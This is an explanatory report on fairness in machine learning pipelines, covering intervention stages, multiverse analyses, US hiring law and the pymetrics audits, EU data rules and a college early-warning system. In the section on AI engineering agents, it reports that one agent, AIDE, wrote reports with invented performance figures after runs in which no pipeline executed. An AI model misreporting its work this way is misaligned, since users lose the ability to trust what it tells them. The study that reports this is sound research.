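Group cut-offs also make it easier to see who decides how much inequality is acceptable. A developer can train one model, and a manager or public body can then compare the options and choose the permitted gap. In-processing usually requires more training for each new level of fairness, and the models that Cruz and Hardt trained this way varied widely in the gap they achieved. An engineer may therefore end up deciding the gap by keeping the run that looks best.

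Intervening at a different stage cannot make up for a badly chosen fairness criterion. In a simulation by Wilms and Heitz, a decision-maker gains 1 from each correct positive decision and loses 0.5 from each wrong one, while the person affected gains 1 if the decision is correct and loses 1 if it is wrong. This could describe a hospital treatment that saves people who are ill but has severe side effects for people who are not. If someone's chance of being ill is p, treating them is worth an average of 1.5p − 0.5 to the hospital and 2p − 1 to the patient. If the hospital must give two groups the same average benefit, the best rule in the simulation treats people in the better-off group only if their chance of illness is *below* a cut-off.

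This happens because the hospital has to lower that group's average benefit with the smallest loss to itself. Treating a patient with a 10% chance of illness lowers the group's total benefit by 0.8, and the hospital loses 0.35. Refusing a patient with a 90% chance lowers the total by the same amount, but the hospital loses 0.85. The hospital therefore starts by treating people who are unlikely to be ill. If the averages still differ once everyone in the group is being treated, it withdraws treatment from the people most likely to be ill. This is an extreme form of levelling down. Wilms and Heitz expect any method that looks for the best trade-off to move towards the same rule, but staff would notice it more easily as a written cut-off than inside a trained model.

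### 61,440 versions of one system

Cruz and Hardt compared fairness methods while keeping the data and the evaluation fixed. Simson and colleagues instead used no fairness method and varied decisions that developers often make without thinking about fairness. Their task was to predict which people under 65 with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
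| Features to leave out | None, race, sex, or both |
| Racial groups to drop from training | None, the smallest, the two smallest, all but the two largest, or "some other race" |
| Age | Exact, or grouped in one of three ways |
| Income | Exact, or grouped in one of three ways |
| Scaling of numbers | Yes or no |
| Encoding of ordered categories | One column per category, or a single number |
| Type of model | Four common types |
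| Split into training and test data | Random, or balanced by insurance status, race, or both |
| Cut-off | A score of 0.5, or a fixed share of people (10% or 25%) counted as uninsured |

Simson and colleagues trained a model for each of the 61,440 combinations. They call this a multiverse analysis, after a method psychologists introduced to check whether a finding depends on how researchers handled the data. The equalised odds gap ranged from 0 to 1. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72% and was only weakly related to the gap (a correlation of 0.19), so developers could often find a fairer model that performed about as well.

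They then calculated how much of the variation in the gap each decision explained. The split into training and test data explained 37.5%, its interaction with the cut-off 31.3%, and the cut-off by itself 8.1%. Every other decision or combination explained less than 1%, including the decision to leave race out of the features. The interaction was strong enough to reverse the ranking of the cut-offs. The 10% cut-off gave the least fair models when the split was balanced by insurance status, but the fairest on average with any other split.

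The split's large effect is surprising, since splitting the data is usually treated as routine. Small group sizes may partly explain it. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data, which would mean about three people in a test set of 30,000. If only one of them has public insurance, the group's true positive rate must be 0% or 100%. Because the measure takes the largest difference between any two groups, a single person can move it close to 1. Repeating the analysis with five random seeds gave similar results, but a group this small causes the same problem with every seed.

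The other experiment offers some support for this explanation. When Cruz and Hardt predicted public insurance for Black and white people only, their most accurate model had a gap below 0.1. The range from 0 to 1 probably reflects the difficulty of measuring very small groups as much as differences in how the models treat people. Leaving those groups out would give a steadier number, but nobody would check how the system treats them. A developer can show both the differences between groups and the uncertainty in measuring them by reporting each group's result with its margin of error.

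### Choosing a favourable score

Simson and colleagues also kept each model the same and changed only how it was evaluated. An evaluator could compare each racial group separately or compare white people with everyone else. They could include or exclude the groups dropped from training. They could use the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles, San Francisco or US citizens only. Together, these options give 28 ways to evaluate each model, or 1,720,320 scores across all the models.

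For 94.5% of the models, the lowest and highest scores were at least 0.9 apart. Under the standard evaluation, one closely examined model had a gap of 0.64 and another had the worst possible gap of 1. Both got a perfect score of 0 under at least one other evaluation.

A company could therefore run all 28 evaluations and publish the best one. Even an honest team that tries a few and keeps the most sensible-seeming one may end up favouring a good result. If each evaluation had an independent 10% chance of looking fair by luck, at least one of the 28 would do so 95% of the time. Real evaluations overlap, which would lower that figure but not remove the risk.

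Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare such practices to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They distinguish between adding or removing protected attributes while keeping the same fairness measure, and searching for a measure by which the model looks fair. Remedies for p-hacking can help with the first, but Meding and Hagendorff consider remedies for the second to be at an early stage. When base rates differ, fairness criteria conflict, so someone searching for a flattering measure has a good chance of finding one.

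Many of these evaluation choices also need a moral reason. Comparing white people with everyone else can hide poor treatment of one minority behind good treatment of another. Testing only citizens makes sense if the system will serve only citizens. An auditor can ask for these reasons before anyone has seen the scores, so that there is less temptation to invent them to fit the results.

Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the whole range of scores and warn against simply picking the fairest combination of decisions. The analysis need not take much computation, because a random 1% of the models was enough to identify the important decisions. They make no general claim about which decisions matter most, since they studied a single task.

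### Looking for the cause in the pipeline

In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) propose that developers look for the ordinary decision that caused a disparity and change it, instead of adding a correction on top. Replacing cost with illness in the US health-care score was a change of this kind.

Finding the cause of a harm can be difficult. Black and colleagues describe a class of 37 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. After a lecture on how each stage can cause harm, the students still struggled to link a harm to a plausible cause, or a cause to a remedy. One group said a child welfare tool harmed Black families because it had only three racial categories, although no plausible mechanism connects the two.

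In 2020 the US lender Upstart agreed to an inquiry into racial discrimination in its lending model, which found a relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants. The investigators set aside the standard fairness methods and searched more mechanically, by testing different subsets of features. They found a version with less disparity and somewhat lower performance, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its model. Leaving out race or sex had little effect on the gap in the census experiment, so a search limited to features may also miss the decisions that matter most.

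### Combining methods from several stages

Ferrara points out that parts that are fair in isolation may not be fair together, so a developer who intervenes at every stage to avoid choosing one may still build an unfair pipeline. Suppose a firm accepts only applicants who pass two tests, and each test passes half of the men and half of the women. If the same men pass both tests, but every woman who passes one fails the other, the firm will accept half of the men and none of the women.

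Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, tested nine combinations of fairness methods on seven datasets. They divided the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions by the other group's, so a ratio of 1 means demographic parity. When pre-processing left this ratio below 0.8, adding reject option classification raised it each time, while adding an in-processing method did not help. When pre-processing had brought the ratio close to 1, a further correction often pushed it well past 1 and disadvantaged the other group. No combination was best in every case. The second method does not account for how much the first has already corrected, so the developer has to measure again after each step.

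Results on real medical data were worse. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) first tested its methods on artificial datasets, each with a bias that one of the methods was designed to remove. Single methods reduced the equalised odds gap by 0.018 on average and combinations by 0.033, but the combinations lost somewhat more accuracy. The study then predicted strokes among 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

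| Stroke prediction | Single methods | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that reduced the gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Average change in the gap | +0.07 | +0.16 |

Most runs therefore failed to reduce the gap, but a few combinations worked well. For example, reweighting the data and then training several models on samples balanced by group cut the gap of one type of model from 0.063 to 0.014 with almost no change in accuracy. However, this was one of the best of many results, and picking the best result after the fact tends to exaggerate how well a method will work next time.

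Differences in testing may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the success of group cut-offs in the census experiment. Cruz and Hardt tested their models on a random part of the same data, while Souligne and colleagues trained on patients from some states and tested on later patients from others. Between the training and test groups, the share of Black patients rose from 9% to 28% and the stroke rate from 7% to 15%, so a correction that suited the training patients may not have suited the new ones. Some of the failures may also be noise, because the test group was small. If Black and white patients had strokes at the same rate, it contained only about 100 Black patients who had one, and fewer in each subgroup once the researchers divided them by sex. Even so, a hospital that buys a model is usually in a position closer to the stroke test, so it cannot assume that a fairness method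 will help just because it worked on the developer's data.

### Pipelines built by AI agents

Software agents based on language models can now make all of these decisions without a person reviewing them. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked two such agents, AIDE and MLZero, to build a classifier that detects malignant skin lesions in photographs. The training data had more than 17,000 images labelled by skin tone. They wrote four versions of the request, each as if it came from a dermatologist, and ran each version seven times per agent.

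| Request | What AIDE's pipelines did about skin tone |
|---|---|
| Classify the lesions | Nothing |
| Also be fair towards skin tone | Nothing |
| Also minimise the accuracy gap between light and dark skin | 3 of 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it |
| Also consider methods such as reweighting | All 7 measured the gap and intervened |

Given the plain request for fairness, MLZero used skin tone as an input and gave more weight to the rarer diagnosis, regardless of skin tone. Even when the request named possible methods, only two of its seven pipelines reweighted the images by skin tone.

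None of this made the classifiers reliably fairer. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a classifier ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so guessing scores 50%. The agents' pipelines scored at least ten points below a panel of dermatologists, and for the darkest skin tones they were often close to guessing. Reweighting could not fix scores that poor. Group cut-offs would not have worked well either, because equalised odds would then require nearly random decisions for everyone. Cases like this need an earlier intervention, such as collecting more images of dark skin. The fairest pipeline was written by people, who used a cleaned version of the dataset and considered the gap between skin tones when choosing which version of the model to keep.

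The agents used OpenAI models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1, so newer agents may do much better. But even a more skilled agent told to "be fair" would have to choose a fairness criterion, a set of groups and an acceptable loss of accuracy, because the instruction specifies none of them. The dermatologist would have to find those choices in the code or rely on the agent's report. Before the researchers fixed a fault in AIDE, some of its runs finished without executing any pipeline successfully, and the agent still wrote reports with invented performance figures.

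## Job screening and how law steers the choice

In US hiring, the law makes some of the choices that AI agents would otherwise have to guess when asked to "be fair". Regulators list the groups to compare and suggest how far the groups' results may differ, and Congress has banned separate cut-offs by race or sex. These rules affect many people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and many buy them from the same few vendors.

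### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. One of the two forms of discrimination it covers is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of one of these characteristics, for example by refusing to hire women as drivers. Developers often take the ban on disparate treatment as a rule against using protected attributes as model inputs, as Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

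Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes more people from one group without a good enough reason. The employer's intent doesn't matter. A claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory practice that would serve the employer equally well. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a trucking company that rejected women because of a test, although many of them had already done the work successfully. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, secured relief for the women in 2021. Burrows chaired the EEOC from 2021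 to 2025.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for spotting such cases. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues, following EEOC guidance, also require the gap to be statistically significant:

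z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) ≥ 1.96

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the groups had equal chances, a gap this large in either direction would occur about one time in 20.

| Invented results for one job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Ratio | z |
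|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 300 of 500 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.75 | 2.77 |
| Fewer Black applicants | 300 of 500 (60%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0.75 | 1.86 |
| Three more Black applicants selected | 300 of 500 (60%) | 48 of 100 (48%) | 0.80 | 2.22 |
| 19 fewer white applicants selected | 281 of 500 (56%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.80 | 2.05 |

Only the first row counts as adverse impact. The second row has the same gap, but 40 people are too few to rule out chance. The last two rows pass because the ratio reaches 0.8, though the last one reaches it by levelling down.

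The four-fifths rule is a loose form of demographic parity, so it does not account for whether the people selected can do the job. Its result also depends on comparing selection rates instead of rejection rates. If a test passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, but the second group fails five times as often.

### The ban on separate cut-offs

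The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote disparate impact into Title VII. It also made it illegal to adjust employment test scores, or to use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. With this ban, Congress ended a practice from the 1980s in which the federal employment service ranked people who took its aptitude test against others of their own race.

An employer with a ratio of 0.75 therefore cannot legally lower the cut-off for Black applicants, although group cut-offs did at least as well as any other method on US census data. The reject option in effect also sets different cut-offs by group, so the same ban applies. The employer can still replace the test with one that gives an acceptable ratio when all applicants have the same cut-off.

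Doing this before anyone applies is also safer. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before giving it. A vendor who compares models on old data, before any applicant has a result to lose, is in a better position than New Haven was.

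So a US vendor may correct its models before deployment without having a view about which stage is best for intervening, although Congress did have a view, at least about decisions that depend on an applicant's race or sex.

### How pymetrics chose its models

Wilson and colleagues examined pymetrics, a job-screening vendor, in summer 2020. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, the employer had some of its high-performing staff, usually 50 to 100, play the same games. pymetrics then trained a model to tell these employees apart from a sample of past players who stood in for likely applicants. The model used features of how people played and no information about race or sex.

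The target was therefore whether someone plays like the employer's best current staff. This is a proxy for doing the job well, and it carries over any unfairness in how the employer hired and rated those people.

pymetrics tested its models on a further group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex, with equal shares from each group. It searched for combinations of features that predicted well with little disparity, rejected any model with a ratio below 0.8, and deployed the best-performing model that remained. If no model passed, staff could ask the employer to reconsider which employees to learn from. Otherwise they deployed nothing.

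| Invented candidate | Accuracy | Ratio if the top 50% pass | Ratio if the top 30% pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 74% | 0.84 | 0.77 | Rejected |
| Model 2 | 72% | 0.88 | 0.82 | Deployed |
| Model 3 | 71% | 0.97 | 0.95 | Passes, but less accurate |

Choosing the third model would nearly remove the disparity and lower accuracy by one percentage point, but a model gets no credit for exceeding the minimum of 0.8. Whoever sets the minimum decides how much accuracy an employer should give up for equality, and pymetrics took its figure from the regulators.

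The table has two ratios because pymetrics tested each model at two cut-offs. A stricter cut-off usually lowers the ratio. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The ratio is 0.84 if half of the higher-scoring group passes, 0.78 if 30% passes, and 0.69 if 10% passes. The same model can thus satisfy the rule for an employer that interviews a large share of applicants and break it for one that interviews a small share.

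This method works only if some of the models that predict well also have small gaps, so it relies on predictive multiplicity. It changes neither the training records nor the scores of a finished model. Besides its legal reason for using the method, pymetrics had a practical one, because pre-processing and in-processing would have required the race and sex of the employees in the training data, which employers may not want to hand over. Testing a finished model requires that information only from the vendor's own volunteers.

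### What the audit did and did not check

Wilson and colleagues checked whether pymetrics did what it claimed. They read the code from eight modelling notebooks, one of them with its full data, and confirmed that it calculated the ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial and ethnic categories. They also manipulated the data on current employees to try to produce biased models, and the code flagged every one that resulted. A data scientist could still skip the tests and upload a model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which Wilson and colleagues considered reasonable.

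Wilson and colleagues also checked how pymetrics handled missing data. Some players skip parts of the games, and pymetrics filled each gap with the typical value among all players. This could have distorted the fairness tests, because some groups skipped more often than others and groups also played differently. The model still passed when they filled the gaps in other ways.

pymetrics passed the audit, but the two sides had agreed in advance what it would leave out. Wilson and colleagues would not question the four-fifths rule, the list of groups or the decision to test models after training. They did not examine whether the games measure anything that matters for a job, or how the company monitored its models once real applicants were using them. The audit therefore shows that the company applied its fairness standard faithfully, and leaves open whether the standard was a good one.

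pymetrics paid for the work and some of its employees are co-authors. To protect their independence, the auditors took the money as a grant to their university, received it before they delivered any findings, and kept the right to publish unfavourable results.

One of the exclusions, combinations of race and sex, shows how the law can discourage a vendor from doing more. pymetrics was interested in testing these combinations, which can reveal disparities that separate tests for race and sex miss. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and a model recommends 60 white men, 56 white women, 58 Black men and 44 Black women. The ratio of recommendation rates is 0.85 for women compared with men and 0.88 for Black compared with white applicants, so the model passes. For Black women compared with white men, the ratio is 0.73, which would fail. But regulators did not treat such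 combinations as separate groups, and Wilson and colleagues explain that choosing a less accurate model to satisfy a standard outside the regulations could have exposed the company to legal challenges.

### Four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues later obtained records from the same company, pymetrics, which could not edit or block the research. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The researchers treated a score above 0.5 as a recommendation and anything lower as a likely rejection, because recruiters with thousands of applications rarely look at people the model does not recommend.

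| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications recommended, all positions together | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the highest rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Share of positions with adverse impact | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

When all positions are pooled, every group's impact ratio is well above 0.8, as the company's own researchers had found. But US guidelines apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position with at least 30 applicants from a group, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten positions. Positions with adverse impact against the applicant's own group received 25.87% of applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants.

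Pooling hides such results because a high ratio in one job can offset a low one in another. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs. The first model recommends 60% of the white applicants and 42% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The second recommends 50% and 55%. Together, the models recommend 55% of the white applicants and 48.5% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.88.

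The 25.87% figure covers applications to the affected positions, not just rejections caused by the disparity. If those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have succeeded, or about 7% of all applications from Black applicants. The corresponding number for Asian applicants is 29,320.

Many models passed tests before deployment but failed in use, perhaps for a reason Wilson and colleagues had warned about: the volunteers in the test group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. Amsterdam's welfare check had the same problem when it moved from past investigations to ordinary applicants. The audit also did not cover the versions of the process that pymetrics customised for some clients.

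Some of the failures may be due to chance. The significance test checks whether two selection rates differ at all, not whether their true ratio is below 0.8. A model with a true ratio of 0.82 can therefore have an observed ratio below 0.8 in one set of applicants and be counted as having adverse impact. But only 40% of applicants stated their race, so many positions had too few people to test. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to be underestimates for that reason.

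Adverse impact also does not prove illegality. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and could not tell whether pymetrics had a fairer model available at similar cost. Their results come from games and may not carry over to tools that read résumés, including language models.

New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers. An auditor who pooled data this way could miss what this study found. The choice of whether to pool determines whether an advantage in one job can offset a disadvantage in another.

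### Refused by every employer

The study also found that some people were not recommended for any position they applied for, a harm that group comparisons cannot detect. This happened to 4% of those who applied for ten positions. The average rejection rate per position was 42%. If ten employers each rejected applicants independently at that rate, only about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected by all ten. That calculation is rough, because rejection rates vary between positions, but however many positions people applied for, the share rejected from all of them was higher than chance would predict.

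The likely reason is that pymetrics stored each person's gameplay and reused it for up to 330 days, so different models scored the same behaviour, often by similar criteria. In a simulation, the company ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and at least 52 of them recommended each applicant. But people would have to apply for about 25 positions to bring the risk of failing all of them below 0.1%.

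US discrimination law does not protect these people unless the pattern follows a characteristic such as race or sex. Whether they have a moral complaint is disputed. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think that critics should not condemn the use of a single algorithm through a quick analogy with the dangers of planting a single crop. An applicant rejected by ten employers for a good reason has less to complain about than one rejected by all ten because of the same error, and the study could not distinguish between these two cases.

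### Whether hiding group membership is fairer

A vendor that must equalise selection rates without using race or sex in its decisions can still use them in training. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this can penalise people for irrelevant traits. In their simulated example, an employer's past hiring depended only on work experience, and women had less experience and longer hair on average. A model trained to narrow the hiring gap, but not given an applicant's sex when making decisions, learned to favour long hair.

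In a made-up example, such a model gives one point for each year of experience and three for long hair, and hires anyone with at least 11. It hires a long-haired woman with eight years of experience and rejects a short-haired woman with ten. It also hires a long-haired man with eight years, though the correction wasn't intended to help men. If the employer instead required 9 years from women and 11 from men, it would hire the more experienced woman and reject the other two. With separate cut-offs, the employer would never hire someone over a more experienced applicant of the same sex.

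Lipton and colleagues also point out that if sex can be predicted perfectly from the other features, a model can reproduce separate cut-offs without receiving sex as an input. In that case, banning the input changes the rule's form but not its effects.

Defenders of equal treatment can point to another pair of applicants, a woman and a man who each have ten years of experience. Under the separate cut-offs, she gets the job and he does not, and the employer's only reason is their sex. Many people believe that everyone has a claim not to be judged this way, even when the aim is good and the alternative is less accurate. Defenders may add that once employers can set cut-offs by sex or race, some will use them to exclude the people the law was meant to protect.

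That answer is a better defence of using no correction than of the hair-length model. Hair length adds points only because it indicates sex, so the model still scores people by sex, though badly. Someone who objects to separate cut-offs on principle should also object to this model.

The objection applies less to the method pymetrics used. Its models learned only to recognise high performers, so a trait unrelated to performance would not systematically earn points. It could still earn some by chance, because a model trained on 50 employees picks up accidental patterns, and a search through many combinations of features may select one in which those patterns narrow the gap.

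### The federal retreat and the states' response

Someone with a stricter idea of equal treatment would object even to choosing a model because of its racial effects. The US government has moved towards this position. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability wherever possible. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion concluding that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Its main argument, as CBS News quotes it, is that disparate-impact liability tends to "incent — and even coerce — employers to make ...".

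Under the opinion, an employer would only have to show that a test is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. Claimants would have to prove that the specific practice directly caused the disparity, and identify an equally effective alternative that produces a smaller disparity.

Burrows replies that the law prohibits only unjustified disparities, so an employer may keep a job-related test if no alternative is less discriminatory. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson also argue that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

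The pymetrics case partly supports both sides. The company rejected models with a ratio below 0.8 without asking whether their results were justified, which is the kind of pressure the Justice Department has in mind. Yet no applicant's score depended on race. Burrows values the law partly because it pushes employers to check that a tool predicts job performance. The four-fifths rule weakens that incentive, since a vendor that keeps every ratio above 0.8 is less likely to have to defend its games.

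Federal agencies have acted on the new policy in several ways:

- The EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action from July 6, 2026, so employers can no longer defend themselves by saying that they relied on them in good faith, as Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains.
- The office that manages federal personnel removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own rules on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* (2026).
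- The EEOC plans to repeal its interpretive rules in the Uniform Guidelines, and with them its support for the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives November 2026 as the planned date, with effect from January 2027. The EEOC has sent the repeal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.
- On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the reports on workers' race and sex that it had collected from employers for six decades, as Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*.

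None of this changes Title VII. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law. Rejected applicants and state agencies can still sue. After the repeal, employers would have to defend the same claims without the Uniform Guidelines, which, according to National Law Review, gave them an accepted method for proving that a test is job-related.

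In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, responded with the joint *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that unjustified disparate impact is still unlawful under federal and state law, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed. A vendor that sells to employers nationwide therefore still has reason to test its models for disparate impact.

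The federal retreat leaves the ban on separate cut-offs in place, so it does not reopen post-processing by race or sex. It removes some of the pressure to correct models, and makes it riskier to choose a less accurate model to get a better ratio of selection rates. If the repeal goes through, a vendor that keeps the 0.8 threshold will have to give its own reasons, whereas in 2020 it could treat 0.8 as the regulators' number.

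### Sensitive data in the European Union

A vendor cannot calculate any of these ratios without knowing which groups people belong to. With limited exceptions, EU data protection law prohibits companies from processing data on race, ethnic origin, religion or health, but this prohibition does not cover sex.

The EU AI Act of 2024 added an exception to the limits on using sensitive personal data. It covers high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants. A provider may use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must first show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other companies, and delete it after correcting the bias.

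In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would extend the exception to systems that are not high-risk and to companies that use AI systems. The amendments would also postpone the high-risk rules, which were to apply from August 2, 2026 under the 2024 text.

The duty to delete is easier to meet for a vendor that tests or retrains a model before selling it than for one that uses separate cut-offs, which require data on every new applicant's group for as long as the system runs. European vendors, like American ones, therefore have a legal reason to intervene early, but the European rule protects people's data, while the American ban protects applicants from being judged by race or sex.

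## A college early-warning system whose model cannot be changed

US law stops employers from using separate cut-offs by race or sex, so a hiring vendor has to correct its model earlier. By contrast, a college that buys a predictive system can often adjust only the outputs, because the vendor controls the training and the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments on records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. Some changed almost nothing. Others moved errors from one set of students to another, and two further improved predictions for a group that already had the better ones.

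### A replica treated as closed

An early-warning system estimates each new student's chance of completing their programme, and advisers contact those whose chance looks low. The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's own model, so they built a replica of the same general type from 168,550 records of first-semester students (97,599 domestic and 70,951 international), with 42,138 of the records set aside for testing. After training the replica, they did not allow any method to inspect or retrain it. Five of the six methods used only its scores, students' groups and past outcomes. The sixth also used the college's own student data to train a substitute model.

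Success meant completing the programme within the time allowed. Withdrawal, academic failure and transfer all counted as failure, so a student who transferred had the same label as one who failed every course.

In this study, "positive" means predicted success, so a false positive is a struggling student whom nobody contacts. A false negative is a student who would have been fine but takes up an adviser's time and may feel singled out. Before any correction, the replica flagged about 18% of students as at risk but missed nearly half of those who did not complete.

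### Where the errors went

The researchers ran each method separately for age, gender and residency.

| Method | What it does | Predictions changed (age / gender / residency) |
|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Adjusts a single cut-off for everybody | 1,189 / 942 / 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Recalibrates the scores separately for each group | 23 / 0 / 0 |
| Reject option | Near the cut-off, predicts success for one group and failure for the rest | 1,693 / 1,688 / 1,141 |
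| Bias scores | Reverses predictions whose estimated bias is above a limit | 0 / 4,842 / 76 |
| Bias mitigation | Uses a substitute model to estimate how a prediction would differ if the student belonged to another group, and replaces some of those that differ most | 86 / 0 / 706 |
| Group-balanced prediction | Sets a cut-off for each group so that about half of it is predicted to succeed | 14,326 / 14,329 / 15,485 |

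The next table gives the false positive rate, which is how often the model predicted success for students who did not complete.

| Struggling students missed | Under 25 | 25–35 | Over 35 | Women | Men | Domestic | International |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 43% | 62% | 67% | 56% | 41% | 44% | 56% |
| GetFair | 49% | 67% | 71% | 61% | 45% | 50% | 56% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 43% | 62% | 68% | 56% | 41% | 44% | 56% |
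| Reject option | 36% | 56% | 63% | 50% | 34% | 38% | 58% |
| Bias scores | 43% | 62% | 67% | 84% | 73% | 44% | 55% |
| Bias mitigation | 43% | 62% | 67% | 56% | 41% | 44% | 77% |
| Group-balanced prediction | 12% | 13% | 16% | 12% | 12% | 16% | 9% |

The bias-score method shows most clearly how a fairness measure can improve while students do worse. For gender, the goal was equal opportunity, which here means that successful women and successful men are equally likely to get a correct prediction. The gap fell from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3 because the method predicted success for almost everyone. By the published rates, about 3,400 of the 4,842 students whose prediction it changed did not complete, and they would have dropped off advisers' lists. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the figures on a college's dashboard look fairer while the errors that affect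 students stay the same or get worse. They do not use the term to suggest that anyone intends to deceive.

This result also depends on which outcome the developers called positive, so two colleges could announce the same fairness criterion and protect different students. In this study, equal opportunity protects successful students from needless flags but does not cover struggling students. If the developers had treated a flag as the positive prediction, the same criterion would have required the system to find equal shares of struggling women and struggling men.

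Group-balanced prediction missed far fewer struggling students, but only because it flagged about half of all students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The method also flagged half of the international students who went on to succeed, compared with 2% under the uncorrected model. The researchers had chosen the target of 50% predicted success. A target of 82% would have equalised the groups with about as many flags as the uncorrected model, so demographic parity does not inherently overload advisers.

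### Group size as a sign of disadvantage

The reject option and bias mitigation both require a choice of which group to favour. In the researchers' code, both methods favoured the smallest group. When students were grouped by residency, that was international students, although the model already predicted success for 92% of them and only 76% of domestic students.

Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their rate of predicted success to 96%. About 580 of the 706 students did not complete, so the share of such international students whom the model missed rose from 56% to 77%. Mitigation changed predictions for the same group in all 20 repeat runs with different random seeds.

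The researchers ran both methods again, this time favouring the group with the lowest rate of predicted success. Bias mitigation changed no predictions, because other parts of the code also assumed that the group in need of correction would be a minority. The reject option's changes to predictions reversed direction.

| Group favoured by the reject option | Struggling students missed: domestic | Struggling students missed: international | Successful students flagged: domestic | Successful students flagged: international |
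|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| International (smaller group) | 38.4% | 58.2% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
| Domestic (lower predicted success) | 49.9% | 46.2% | 5.2% | 4.3% |

McConvey and colleagues call the original correction misdirected because it widened the gap in predicted success. They add that neither rule shows who is disadvantaged. The gap in predictions may not be an error, because the published rates imply that about 84% of international students completed their programmes, compared with 66% of domestic students.

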